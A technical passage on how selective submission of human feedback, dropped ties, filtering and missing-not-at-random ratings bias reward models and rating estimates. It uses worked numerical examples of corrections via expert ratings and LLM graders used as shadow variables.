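*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model on comparisons as "logistic regression on reward differences", so the same argument applies to comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose that people do not submit every choice they make, and that a choice is exp(g(A) − g(B)) times as likely to enter the dataset if A won as if B won. The function g describes whatever it is about a winning output that makes people submit their choice. Multiplying the two gives

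recorded odds that A beats B = exp([r(A) + g(A)] − [r(B) + g(B)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r + g in place of r, so training finds r + g, up to the usual constant.

For example, suppose output A is correct but blunt and output B is flattering. People prefer A by three to one, but they are six times as likely to submit their rating when they prefer B. B then wins two thirds of the recorded comparisons and gets the higher reward.

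Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the recorded odds for every pair have the form h(A)/h(B) for some positive function h, Bradley–Terry training recovers the preference probabilities in the data as collected. Here h is exp(r + g), so the theorem applies. They do not discuss choices that people made but never submitted, so they do not state the conclusion about r + g, which follows from their theorem and the odds-ratio argument.

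Such comparisons cannot separate r from g, however many are collected. The developer in the example could assume that people prefer B by two to one and submit all their choices equally often. That explanation would predict the recorded data, including comparisons held out for testing, exactly as well as the true explanation.

If two outputs are nearly equal in reward, a small difference in g is enough to reverse their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that when language models are ranked from users' comparisons, removing a very small fraction of the comparisons can change which models rank highest. Ordinary selection is unlikely to remove exactly the most influential comparisons, but it can affect far more comparisons.

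Selection that depends on the prompt or the pair, but not on the winner, is mostly harmless. If users skip comparisons because both answers are long, g is the same for A and B and cancels. This assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues show that if it is not, training finds the closest fit, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. The choice of pairs then affects the rewards. Bartlett and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deleted flight crew records based only on age. The estimates fell by about 10%, probably because flying hours mattered less for older crew and the model did not allow for this.

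*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews work in which statisticians model the missing comparisons directly, assuming a logistic formula for the chance that a comparison is missing. According to the review, even with such an assumption, it may take a very large number of observations to tell whether selection depends on the preference or is completely random.

### Randomised order, ties and disagreements

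Developers often randomise which output appears on the left. This removes all the bias from selection that depends on the winner's *side*. Suppose people prefer A by three to one but are twice as likely to submit a choice if the left-hand output won. Each output gains equally when it is on the left, so the pooled odds are still three to one.

If people instead lean towards *choosing* the left-hand output, randomisation keeps the order right but shrinks the gap. If the lean doubles the odds for whichever output is on the left, A's odds of three to one become six to one on the left and 1.5 to one on the right, which pool to about 2.7 to one. A developer who logs the side can correct this too by adding a term for it, much as *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) does for home advantage in sport. But randomisation does nothing about g,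 because an answer is equally flattering on either side.

The effect of discarding ties is harder to judge, since a tie has no winner. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties in a preference dataset where they make up 26% of the annotations. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two classical models of how ties arise, and dropping ties biases the estimated reward gap in only one of them. In Davidson's model, the ratio of A's wins to B's wins still equals exp(r(A) − r(B)), so dropping ties introduces no bias. In Rao and Kupper's model, people call a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. With the threshold that Chen and colleagues use, if exp(r(A) − r(B)) is 3, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 10% and the rest are ties. Dropping the ties then gives odds of five to one and an estimated reward gap of 1.61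 instead of 1.10.

Forcing people to choose has the opposite effect. In their paper on ties, Liu and colleagues prove that if people pick at random when they see no difference, the fitted gap is too small but has the right sign. In the same example, the fitted gap would be 0.85. So under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties and forcing a choice both preserve the order of A and B. Dropping ties can also help in practice. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the training data for a standard method made the results worse, although versions of the method that modelled ties explicitly avoided this.

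In the earlier example of three independent annotators, keeping only unanimous verdicts tripled the reward gap. This fits the formula r + g exactly, with g equal to 2r, so the order is correct and the developer could offset the exaggeration by scaling the rewards down. Real filtering is rarely this simple. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree. Annotators with similar backgrounds may share a taste that other users lack, and keeping only the samples they agree on would then strengthen that taste in the data.

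Developers also filter comparisons with an existing reward model. If a developer kept each comparison with a probability equal to the old model's predicted chance of the recorded result, g would equal the old model's reward, and the new model would learn the sum of the people's rewards and the old model's. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a related filter on tens of millions of pairs, keeping a pair without further checks if their existing model was confident in the recorded winner. Pairs that pass such a filter can't correct the old model's confident mistakes. Other pairs could go to AI annotators guided by human-verified examples, though, and the best of the resulting reward models beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks. Removing careless or mistaken labels may have helped more than the selection hurt, but the benchmark scores don't separate the two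 effects.

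## Using several ratings of the same output

A developer can know which of two styles is better without knowing what share of answers is good. A second rating of the same answers, from a different person, can sometimes make that share recoverable. It can help even if it is missing for most answers, because each rating may explain why the other is missing. This idea comes from papers on surveys and medicine, and the examples here with users and experts apply their theorems to feedback.

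### A user rating and an expert rating

Suppose a user and an expert could each rate every answer. Y1 is the rating the user would give, and Y2 is the expert's. R1 and R2 indicate whether the log contains Y1 and Y2, respectively.

Suppose also that Y1 affects whether the expert rates, Y2 affects whether the user rates, and neither affects its own indicator. The graph then has two crossed arrows, Y1 → R2 and Y2 → R1, and some association between Y1 and Y2. The first arrow fits a company whose staff read conversations and pass those where the user sounds annoyed to experts. The second is less obvious because users don't know what an expert would say, but Y2 can stand in for faults that an expert would notice, such as a bug that later brings the user back to the chat, where the rating buttons are.

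These ratings are MNAR, and the usual correction gets stuck. To correct the user ratings, the developer has to condition on the expert's rating, which is often missing. To correct the expert ratings, the developer has to condition on the user's, which is often missing too. Mohan and Pearl call this a deadlock and show how to break it. In the crossed graph, R1 is independent of Y1 and R2 given Y2, and R2 is independent of Y2 and R1 given Y1. It follows that

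P(Y1, Y2) = P(Y1, Y2, R1 = 1, R2 = 1) / [P(R1 = 1 | Y2, R2 = 1) × P(R2 = 1 | Y1, R1 = 1)].

The log contains everything on the right-hand side. In the following example, users rate 5% of the answers experts would call good and 20% of those experts would call bad. Experts rate 10% of the answers users would call good and 40% of those users would call bad.

| User's verdict | Expert's verdict | Answers | Rated by both | Weight | Weighted count |
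| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | 5,000 | 25 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Good | Bad | 2,000 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Bad | Good | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Bad | Bad | 2,000 | 160 | 12.5 | 2,000 |

The developer can't see the third column but can work out the weights. Users also rated 45 (5%) of the 900 answers that experts rated good and 200 (20%) of the 1,000 that experts rated bad. Experts also rated 10% of the 650 answers that users rated good and 40% of the 450 that users rated bad. An answer that both an expert and a user rated good therefore has a weight of 1 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 200.

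The raw share of answers rated good is 59% for users and 47% for experts. Weighting gives the correct shares, 70% for users and 60% for experts. The 95% confidence interval for the users' weighted share is roughly 65% to 75%.

### When the full law is recoverable

A realistic graph for two ratings may have more arrows than this. *Full Law Identification in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and Shpitser, 2020) shows which arrows prevent recovery of the *full law*, the joint distribution of the ratings, the features and the indicators. (The *target law* is the distribution of the ratings and features alone.) If the graph has no latent variables and every pattern of recorded and missing ratings has nonzero probability, the full law is recoverable exactly when the graph has no self-censoring arrow and no *colluder*.

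In a colluder, a rating and its own indicator both have arrows into another indicator, as in Y1 → R2 ← R1. To recover the full law from such a graph, the developer has to know how R2 depends on Y1 among the answers with R1 = 0, but the log has no Y1 for those answers.

The theorem is complete, meaning that when the condition fails, no method can recover the full law from the graph and the data alone. Earlier algorithms could fail even when the full law was recoverable, as in the paper's example of a medical database with missing entries for patients' smoking habits, tar deposits and bronchitis diagnoses. Smokers are more likely to be tested for tar and bronchitis, one test tends to lead to the other, and doctors who suspect bronchitis ask about smoking. The most general algorithm then available fails on this graph.

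Every graph that meets the condition is a special case of the *no-self-censoring model*. This model assumes that each indicator is independent of its own rating, given all the other ratings, the other indicators and the recorded features. It allows any rating to affect whether people give the other ratings, and it allows the indicators to depend on one another. *Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (Phung, Reese and colleagues, 2025) draws the dependence between indicators as undirected lines, which can represent feedback.

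For two ratings, the proof splits the chance of each pattern of indicators into three parts:

P(R1, R2 | Y1, Y2) = P(R1 | R2 = 1, Y2) × P(R2 | R1 = 1, Y1) × OR(R1, R2) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first two parts are in the log. The third is an odds ratio, which is 1 unless both ratings are missing. It then compares the odds that the user's rating is missing when the expert's is also missing with the same odds when the expert's is present. An odds ratio is the same whichever indicator one starts from. Starting from R1, the model's assumption implies that it doesn't depend on Y1, and starting from R2, that it doesn't depend on Y2. So it depends on neither rating, and the developer can calculate it from the number of answers that nobody rated.

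In the crossed graph the odds ratio is 1, and the graph correctly predicts that neither person rated 7,245 of the 10,000 answers. Suppose the log instead had 14,490 unrated answers and was otherwise the same. The crossed graph would not fit this log, because its weighted counts would still add up to 10,000 and the log would contain 17,245 answers. The no-self-censoring model would fit it with an odds ratio of 2, and the users' share of good answers would be 74% instead of 70%. But two good-or-bad ratings can't test this model, because its odds ratio can always be set to match the number of answers that nobody rated.

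With latent common causes, the full law is unrecoverable if the graph contains a path from a rating to its own indicator on which every recorded or partly recorded node in between is a collider. This includes paths with no such nodes in between. Quality that affects both Y1 and Y2 but neither indicator does no harm. But suppose some answers attract more attention from both users and experts, for unrecorded reasons. If Y1 also affects R2, the graph contains the path Y1 → R2 ← attention → R1, so the full law can't be recovered.

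The number of possible patterns of missing ratings doubles with each additional rater, so ten raters have 1,024 patterns, and many may never occur. If each answer goes to three out of fifty annotators, no answer has a complete set of ratings. Phung and colleagues give an algorithm that fills in missing values using only the patterns that do occur, and it uses the graph's independences to make up for some of the patterns that don't. In their simulations, its results were about as good as those of a standard imputation program when the data were MAR, and less biased when they were MNAR. They also work through an example with no complete cases.

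### Sending badly rated answers to an expert

A developer may send an answer to an expert because a user rated it bad. The decision depends on whether the user rated the answer and on what the rating was, so both R1 and Y1 have arrows into R2. This structure is a colluder, so by the theorem the full law cannot be recovered from the graph alone.

But if software makes the decision using only the log, the developer knows that a rating the user never gave can't affect it, even though the arrows don't show this. Among answers with R1 = 0, the chance of reaching an expert is therefore the same whatever Y1 would have been. That chance was the part the colluder made unrecoverable, but here the developer can look it up.

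Suppose the software sends experts every answer rated bad, a random 10% of those rated good and a random 2% of the unrated ones.

| User's recorded rating | Answers | Sent to experts | Experts call good | Estimated good among all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 400 | 40 | 36 | 360 |
| Bad | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Blank | 9,500 | 190 | 114 | 5,700 |
| All | 10,000 | 330 | 160 | 6,070 |

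About 61% of all the answers are good by the experts' standard, compared with 48% of the answers the experts saw. This estimate is correct even if users' verdicts affect whether they rate, because R2 depends only on the log. It requires that experts see some of the answers users didn't rate. If the software sends experts only the answers that users rated badly, 9,900 answers have no chance of an expert rating, so positivity fails.

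Recovering the *users'* share of good answers is harder. As with a single rating, Nabi and colleagues' condition for recovering the target law concerns the propensity, which is now the chance that both ratings are present, given their values. That chance is the product of P(R2 = 1 | Y1, R1 = 1) and the chance that the user rates. The rule fixes the first factor, so we still need to find out what affects R1.

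If neither rating affects R1, the raw 80% is correct. If Y2 affects R1 but Y1 doesn't, the developer can correct for the expert's verdict. Among user-rated answers, after weighting by the rule, users liked 97% of those the experts called good and 31% of those they called bad. Since the experts called 61% of answers good and 39% bad, the corrected share of answers users like is about 71%. If Y1 itself affects R1, which is called self-censoring, that share can't be recovered without further assumptions.

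The situation is different if an employee, not a rule, chooses what to escalate. The employee may read a conversation, notice that the user was annoyed and forward it, even though the user never pressed a button. Y1 then affects R2 despite being unrecorded, and the colluder can leave the developer unable to recover something they need. *Full Law Identification under Missing Data with Categorical Variables* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2024) describes a similar case in medicine, where the decision to order a test may depend on whether there was an earlier test and what it found.

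They prove that the full law can still be recoverable if the ratings fall into a limited number of categories. Suppose that users decide whether to rate at random, and would like 700 of 1,000 unrated answers and dislike 300. Answers with both ratings show that experts approve of 90% of what users like and 30% of what they dislike. Of the 1,000 answers, experts rated some, calling 99 good and 91 bad. If a is the number of liked answers they rated and b the number of disliked ones, then

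0.9a + 0.3b = 99

0.1a + 0.7b = 91.

The solution is a = 70 and b = 120, so experts rated 10% of the liked answers and 40% of the disliked ones. If experts approved of liked and disliked answers equally often, the equations would not have a unique solution. The experts' scale also needs at least as many levels as the users' scale. If users score answers from 1 to 5 and experts only call them good or bad, there are two equations with five unknowns. In general, the coefficient matrix must have full rank, and R1 must be independent of Y2 given the other ratings and indicators.

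The method needs a lot of data. In Tikka and Karvanen's simulations with two-level variables, the typical error in the estimated response probabilities was 0.07 with 1,000 cases and 0.008 with 100,000. With four-level variables, the errors were 0.11 and 0.019. They also applied the method to a survey of 11,708 Finnish graduates, using a question about student loans and a later one about income from work. For graduates who skipped the first question and had funded their studies mainly with loans, the estimated probability of answering the second was zero. Tikka and Karvanen conclude that their data contain too little information to estimate such probabilities reliably.

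### Testing whether ratings are missing at random

No log with a single rating per answer can contradict MAR, but a log with two partly recorded ratings can. MAR requires both ratings to be independent of both indicators given the recorded features. Mohan and Pearl derive two consequences that a developer can check:

- Among user-rated answers with the same features, the share that users call good should not depend on whether an expert also rated them.
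- Among expert-rated answers with the same features, the share that experts call good should not depend on whether a user also rated them.

An ordinary chi-squared test can check each one, and the crossed example fails both. Users called 27% of their rated answers good when an expert had also rated them, and 68% when no expert had. Experts called 18% of theirs good when a user had also rated them, and 52% when no user had.

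When the first check fails, Mohan and Pearl suggest adding an arrow between Y1 and R2. If the developer's own software escalates bad ratings, that check is bound to fail, so the developer learns nothing new from it. The second check is then more useful, but the developer has to weight the answers by the escalation rule. In the escalation example, users tended to rate better answers. After weighting, experts judged 74% of the user-rated answers to be good, compared with 60% of the unrated ones. Without weighting, the figure for user-rated answers is only 33%, which wrongly suggests that users tended to rate worse answers, because experts saw every badly rated answer but only a tenth of the well-rated ones.

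A failed test also doesn't identify the cause. Experts could find a difference between rated and unrated answers because Y2 affects R1, because users' own verdicts affect R1, or because quality affects all of these. These explanations call for different corrections.

Passing both tests doesn't confirm MAR either. Suppose users judge answers by tone, experts judge them by accuracy, and tone and accuracy are unrelated. Users could be four times as likely to rate an answer they dislike as one they like, and the expert ratings would still have the same distribution for answers with and without a user rating. Mohan and Pearl prove that we can't test whether a rating is independent of its own indicator, even after conditioning on another rating and its indicator.

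### Two ratings of the same quality

All of these methods except the expert estimate under a known escalation rule assume no self-censoring, at least for the user's rating. This assumption is often reasonable for experts. Xie, Xue and Wang (2026), in *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data*, give the example of a lumbar puncture for suspected Alzheimer's disease. Doctors decide whether to do one based on earlier examinations and the patient's wishes, and the result can't influence that decision because it doesn't exist yet. Similarly, an expert usually receives an answer before forming an opinion of it, although one who is free to skip it may do so after reading it. The assumption is much less plausible for users, who usually have an opinion before they decide whether to rate.

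The quality of the answer being rated is a problem even if users' opinions don't directly affect whether they rate. In the crossed graph, the expert's verdict must account for everything that connects the user's verdict with R1. Nabi and colleagues' doubts about unmeasured common causes apply here, because the answer's quality is an obvious candidate for a common cause when two ratings are of the same answer.

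Suppose half of 10,000 answers are good. Users' verdicts match the quality 80% of the time and experts' verdicts 90% of the time, and experts rate a random fifth of the answers. Users rate 5% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones, because they stay in the chat after a failure. If users rated every answer, they would call 50% good, but only 32% of the recorded user ratings are good. The crossed formula gives 42%, so it removes only about half of the bias. With experts who are right 99% of the time, it gives 49%. The weighted counts add up to 10,000 in both cases, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error.

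Xie and colleagues try to allow for hidden causes by adding a latent factor that affects all the indicators. Given this factor and the other variables, each indicator must be independent of its own variable and of the other indicators. The factor must also be independent of the data and of the latent variables that generated them. A user's free time might be such a factor, but the output's quality can't be, because it affects the ratings.

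Xie and colleagues state that, under their assumptions, the full distribution can be recovered without assuming a particular form for it. This seems to conflict with the 2020 theorem, because a hidden cause of both indicators, combined with crossed arrows, creates the forbidden path. Counting the unknowns for two good-or-bad ratings supports the theorem. The ratings have three free probabilities, the chance that a user rates and the chance that an expert rates add four between them, and the chance that both rate adds another four, one for each pair of verdicts. That makes eleven unknowns, but the log supplies only eight independent values. Xie and colleagues' neural-network method filled in missing values well in simulations that matched their assumptions, with an average error of about 0.71 compared with 0.76 to 1.25 for four other methods. But good performance on particular simulated distributions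 doesn't establish that the log determines the answer in general.

Other researchers allow self-censoring but restrict what else can affect whether a rating is recorded. *Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (Wang, Liu and Luo, 2026) studies an earlier and a later outcome, each of which may affect whether it is itself recorded. For feedback, these could be a user's rating on first reading an answer (Y1) and another a week later, after trying its advice (Y2), with R1 and R2 showing whether each was recorded. In one model, R1 affects R2 but Y1 doesn't, as when people who rate once get into the habit. In the other, R2 depends on Y1 but not on R1, as when people who liked the answer are more willing to reply later.

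Recorded features can help make both models recoverable. The features must not directly affect whether people give the second rating, but they must be related to that rating strongly enough to provide enough equations. If the second rating has five levels, for example, the features need at least five distinct values. The first rating must also be related to the second. The assumption of no direct effect is hard to defend for chatbots, because the type of prompt seems to affect how often people give feedback.

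Wang and colleagues also provide a two-stage test for choosing between the models. The first stage checks whether the fitted models make distinguishable predictions about the recorded data, and the test stops if they don't. The second checks whether one model fits significantly better. If habit and satisfaction both affect the second rating, which seems likely for chatbot users, both models are wrong. The full model, with both arrows and self-censoring of both ratings, is unrecoverable. The test can at best pick the model that fits the recorded data better, which may not be the one that better estimates the missing ratings.

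## Using an automatic grader as a proxy for missing ratings

A second person can rate only some of the answers, but a language model can grade all of them as pass or fail. The model makes mistakes, so the share it passes is not the share that users would call good. But the developer can measure its mistakes on the answers that users rated. Under some conditions, these measurements are enough to recover the share of good answers, even when users' opinions of an answer affect whether they rate it.

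### Shadow variables

Let F be the grade, which the log contains for every answer. F is a *shadow variable* for the rating Y if it meets two conditions:

- *Relevance*: F is associated with Y among answers with the same recorded features X.
- *Exclusion*: F is independent of R given Y and X.

Exclusion means that if two answers have the same features and would get the same verdict from the user, their automatic grades do not help predict which one the user will rate. The grade F therefore drops out of the model of who rates what. *Efficient Nonparametric Inference for Mediation Analysis with Nonignorable Missing Confounders* (2024) explains that a shadow variable gets its name from being "shadowed out" of this model.

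Medical researchers have used shadow variables for years. In an example from *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024), some people do not report how much they drink, perhaps because they drink a lot. The shadow variable is alcoholic hepatitis, which is known for everyone from laboratory data and should not directly affect whether people answer. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) gives an example closer to AI feedback. In a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, some teachers did not return their assessments, possibly because of what they thought of the child, but researchers had a parent's report for every child. The parent's opinion should be related to the teacher's but is unlikely to affect whether a teacher with a given opinion returns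 the form.

For AI feedback, the automatic grade F takes the place of the parent's report. In the missingness graph, the answer's text has arrows into both F and the human rating Y, and Y has an arrow into R, which indicates whether the rating is observed. The only path from F to R is then F ← text → Y → R, and conditioning on Y blocks it. The exclusion restriction, that F is independent of R given Y, therefore holds even with self-censoring, where the rating itself affects whether it is observed.

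### From pass rates to the share of good answers

Suppose the grader has passed or failed all 10,000 answers in the developer's log.

| | Rated good | Rated bad | Unrated | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 360 | 20 | 5,120 | 5,500 |
| Failed | 40 | 80 | 4,380 | 4,500 |

Among the rated answers, the grader passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If exclusion holds, it passes the same percentages of the unrated ones. It passes 55% of all answers, so if p is the share of good answers,

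0.90p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.55, and p = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50.

Half of all the answers are good, but 80% of the rated answers are. The calculation also shows that users rated 8% of the good answers (400 of 5,000) and 2% of the bad ones (100 of 5,000). Before the developer had the automatic grades, the log was equally consistent with 50%, 80% or 94% of answers being good. If those were the true shares, the grader would pass 55%, 76% and 86% of all answers, respectively, and only 55% matches the pass rate in the log.

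Other ways of using the same grades give different figures. Counting the passes gives 55%, while adding the grade to X and assuming that ratings are missing at random gives 67%. The second method assumes that 95% of all passed answers are good because 95% of the rated ones are, but the true figure is 82%.

Mohan and Pearl derive the calculation for people who conceal their income because of its level, using whether each person has enough work experience as the proxy. They write it with matrices, which also covers ratings with more levels. A column vector lists how often each grade occurs, and a matrix gives the chance of each grade for each rating. Multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the vector gives the distribution of ratings.

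The calculation recovers the distribution of Y despite self-censoring because it relies on an assumption that the graph does not encode. Nabi and colleagues point out that shadow variables require this assumption, called relevance. A grader that passed 55% of good answers and 55% of bad ones would fit the same graph, but every value of p would satisfy the equation.

### Completeness

For a pass-or-fail grade and a good-or-bad rating, relevance and exclusion are enough. Miao and colleagues count five unknown probabilities and five independent equations, and credit the proof to a 2003 paper by Ma, Geng and Hu. With more rating levels, the grade must also vary enough to distinguish all of them, a condition called *completeness*. For a rating with M levels, the matrix of grades and ratings must have rank M. The grader therefore needs at least M different grades, and no rating's pattern of grades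 may be a mixture of the others' patterns.

Suppose users rate answers from 1 to 3 and the grader passes 20% of the 1s, 80% of the 2s, 90% of the 3s and 55% of all answers. That overall pass rate fits a mix of half 1s and half 3s, with a mean of 2.0, but it also fits a mix of 42% 1s and 58% 2s, with a mean of 1.58.

Miao and colleagues also give a condition that covers continuous ratings and proxies. Take any two explanations of the log that the developer's assumptions allow. Each consists of a distribution of ratings for each grade, P(Y | F), and a chance of a response for each rating, π(Y). They produce the same recorded ratings if

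P₁(Y | F) / P₂(Y | F) = π₂(Y) / π₁(Y).

The right-hand side does not depend on the grade. The full distribution can be recovered if and only if exactly one explanation satisfies this equation, and many common regression models meet that requirement.

They also extend doubly robust estimation to cases where a rating's value affects whether it is missing. The developer must correctly model how the odds of a missing rating change with the rating. In addition, either the model for ratings and grades or the model for response at a baseline rating must be right. In simulations with 1,500 cases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean about 95% of the time when at least one of these two models was right, and 44% of the time when both were wrong.

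### The cost of a weak grader

A grader can satisfy both conditions and still be nearly useless. Suppose it passes 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones. The share of good answers is then the overall pass rate minus 0.45, divided by 0.10. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate therefore becomes an error of ten points in the estimated share, compared with 1.4 points for the stronger grader.

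Most of the sampling error comes from the rated answers, because the developer has only 100 bad ones to estimate how often the grader passes bad answers. The 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from about 44% to 56% with the stronger grader and from 0% to 100% with the weak one.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, works out in general how a weak proxy reduces precision. For one common type of estimator, the standard error is inversely proportional to the relevance, which Bücker defines as the correlation between the proxy and the part of the outcome it tracks. If the relevance is halved, the analyst therefore needs four times as much data for the same precision.

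A weak proxy does not reduce the *effective sample size*, a standard warning sign in weighted analyses. This is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and is roughly the number of equally weighted ratings that would be as informative. In the example, the 400 good ratings have a weight of 12.5 each and the 100 bad ones a weight of 50, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 312,500 = 320. Bücker proves that it depends on how strongly the outcome and the features affect response, not on the proxy. It is 320 for both the strong and the weak grader, so a developer who checks only this number will not notice that the weak one is useless.

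Ordinary confidence intervals can also mislead. In one of Bücker's simulations, with a relevance of 0.05 and 8,000 cases, the usual 95% interval for the effect of the outcome on response contained the truth 90.5% of the time. A more reliable method's intervals contained it 95% of the time, as intended, but only 7% of them were bounded on both sides. In the other 93%, the data were compatible with arbitrarily strong selection in at least one direction.

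### When the grade is related to who rates

Failures of exclusion are more dangerous because more data does not reveal them. Suppose half the answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good answers that users rated but only 80% of all good answers. It passes 20% of bad answers, rated or not. The overall pass rate is then 50%, so the formula gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 43%, instead of the true 50%.

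A grader could behave this way because its developers trained it on the same ratings. It would then identify good answers more accurately among those it was trained on. Developers can avoid this by measuring the pass rates on rated answers that were not in the training data. This behaviour could also arise if the grader's input includes the whole conversation. If a user's follow-up message raises the grade, and users who write one are also more likely to rate the answer, the grade is related to R even among answers with the same verdict. Giving the grader only the prompt and the answer removes that path.

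Hidden quality is harder to handle. If it affects R other than through the verdict, as in the earlier example of failed code, the graph contains the path F ← quality → R, which conditioning on Y does not block.

Suppose half the answers are of good quality. Users' verdicts match the quality 80% of the time, and the grader's match it 90% of the time. Users rate 5% of the good-quality answers and 10% of the others, regardless of whether they like them. If users rated every answer, 50% of the ratings would be positive, but only 40% of the recorded ratings are. Among rated answers, the grader passes 63% of those users liked and 19% of those they disliked. It passes 50% of all answers, so the formula estimates that 70% of ratings would be positive if every answer were rated. The correction therefore turns a 10-point underestimate into a 20-point overestimate.

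In this case, the developer would do better to add the grade to X and assume MAR, which gives 46%. That method would give exactly 50% if the grader judged quality perfectly. So the grade works best as a shadow variable in one example and as a recorded feature in the other. The developer cannot tell from the log which example applies, because both calculations fit it exactly.

A trait of the rater, such as strictness, causes a similar problem because Y is a collider on the path F ← text → Y ← strictness → R. An answer that a strict user liked is probably better than one a lenient user liked. If strict users also rate more often, the liked answers that were rated are better than the liked answers that weren't, and the grader passes them more often. Here too, adding the user to X may block the path.

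### Bounds from an imperfect grader

For customer ratings, Chen and colleagues drop the completeness requirement and keep exclusion. They call a proxy that satisfies exclusion a *weak shadow variable*. Even random noise qualifies, although it adds no information. The method gives the lowest and highest averages that fit the log, rather than a single figure.

For each rating y, let w(y) be the number of unrated answers for every rated one. Exclusion makes w(y) the same for every grade. The grades of the unrated answers then have to add up correctly, which gives one equation for each grade. For the 10,000 answers, the equations are

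360 × w(good) + 20 × w(bad) = 5,120 (passed)

40 × w(good) + 80 × w(bad) = 4,380 (failed).

The only solution is w(good) = 11.5 and w(bad) = 49, which again gives 5,000 good answers. With five rating levels and two grades, there would be two equations with five unknowns. A computer can then solve a linear program to find the lowest and highest average ratings among the solutions in which no w(y) is negative. If exclusion holds, the range between them is never wider than the worst-case bounds without a proxy. Adding equations from more graders can narrow this range but not widen it.

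With real data, sampling noise can make the equations inconsistent, so Chen and colleagues allow small violations but penalize them. They also found that the ordinary bootstrap, which calculates margins of error by resampling the data, was unreliable here. In a simulation, its 90% upper confidence bounds held only 82% of the time. When they resampled much smaller subsets, the bounds held close to 90% of the time.

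To allow for failures of exclusion, they add a sensitivity parameter. The developer chooses a factor k, and w(y) may then differ between grades by up to a factor of k above or below its overall value. When k is 1, exclusion holds exactly. Applied to the 10,000 answers, the method gives these ranges:

| Factor k | Share of good answers |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 46% to 54% |
| 1.5 | 40% to 58% |
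| 2 | 28% to 64% |

Small differences in pass rates can correspond to large values of k. The grader that passed 90% of rated good answers and 80% of all good answers failed 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. If users rate 8% of good answers, as before, k must be slightly above 2 to cover that difference. Even so, the range for a factor of 2 is much narrower than the worst-case range of 4% to 99%.

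### An experiment with customer-service dialogues

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 real dialogues between customers of the Chinese retailer JD.com and an automated service system. Independent annotators, not the customers, had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5, so the researchers knew the true average. About 91% of the ratings were 3s or 4s.

The researchers simulated which ratings would be missing. For each dialogue, a language model played a survey participant and gave the probability that this person would leave a rating. They used these probabilities to randomly choose which ratings to hide, and repeated the exercise with three different models as the simulated customers.

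Three models also acted as graders, using twelve kinds of prompt. In some, the grader had to answer as that particular customer, in others as a typical customer or a neutral service auditor. The questions covered overall satisfaction, how well the system handled the request, and whether the customer achieved their goal.

No grader's scores closely matched the annotators' ratings. The average rank correlation between the two was between 0.29 and 0.39, depending on the prompt. Even so, using a grade cut the average width of the range by about 89%, from 2.05 rating points to 0.23. The midpoint of the range was off by 0.06 points on average, about 41% less than the error of classical methods for ratings that are missing not at random. One of those methods treats the grade as an ordinary feature, as in the calculation that gave 67%.

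Yes-or-no questions about whether the customer's problem was solved gave the narrowest ranges, averaging 0.16 points, even though two grades cannot satisfy completeness for five rating levels. Most ratings were 3 or 4, which probably helped because the grader mainly had to distinguish between those two levels.

The researchers could test exclusion because they knew all the ratings. They rejected it in 11% of the combinations of prompt and grader when one model simulated the customers, 17% with another and 47% with the third. The violations were small in absolute terms. Among dialogues with the same rating, the gap between the highest and lowest chances of a response across grades averaged less than 4.5 percentage points for every prompt.

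These results may not carry over to chatbots. Without a grade, the range is 2.05 wide on a five-point scale, which implies that about half the simulated customers left a rating. If only 5% of users rate, a gap of four percentage points could nearly double the chance of a rating or almost eliminate it. Real users may also behave differently from language models playing customers. The experiment shows that a mediocre grader can narrow the range a great deal when exclusion roughly holds, but not whether exclusion roughly holds for real users.

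### Proxies when the selector is a prediction model

A variable chosen because it seems unrelated to selection can be useless as a proxy. Bücker re-examined a study he had co-authored, which tried to estimate how a German bank's rejected loan applicants would have repaid. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, using a scorecard with 13 characteristics. The original study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance among these characteristics.

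It was also almost unrelated to repayment. Its contribution to predicting default had a chi-squared value of 0.33, against a conventional minimum of 10. The data therefore gave little information about how selective the bank had been. A good risk's odds of acceptance were estimated to be between 1.6 and about 630,000 times those of a bad risk with the same characteristics (95% range), and Bücker does not claim that even this range is reliable.

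None of the other characteristics would have worked either, and Bücker argues that this was to be expected. Suppose a bank predicts default as well as its type of formula allows, and accepts applicants based only on the predicted risk and chance. If a characteristic improves the prediction, the formula uses it, so changing it changes the applicant's probability of acceptance. Exclusion then fails, so the characteristic cannot be a valid shadow variable.

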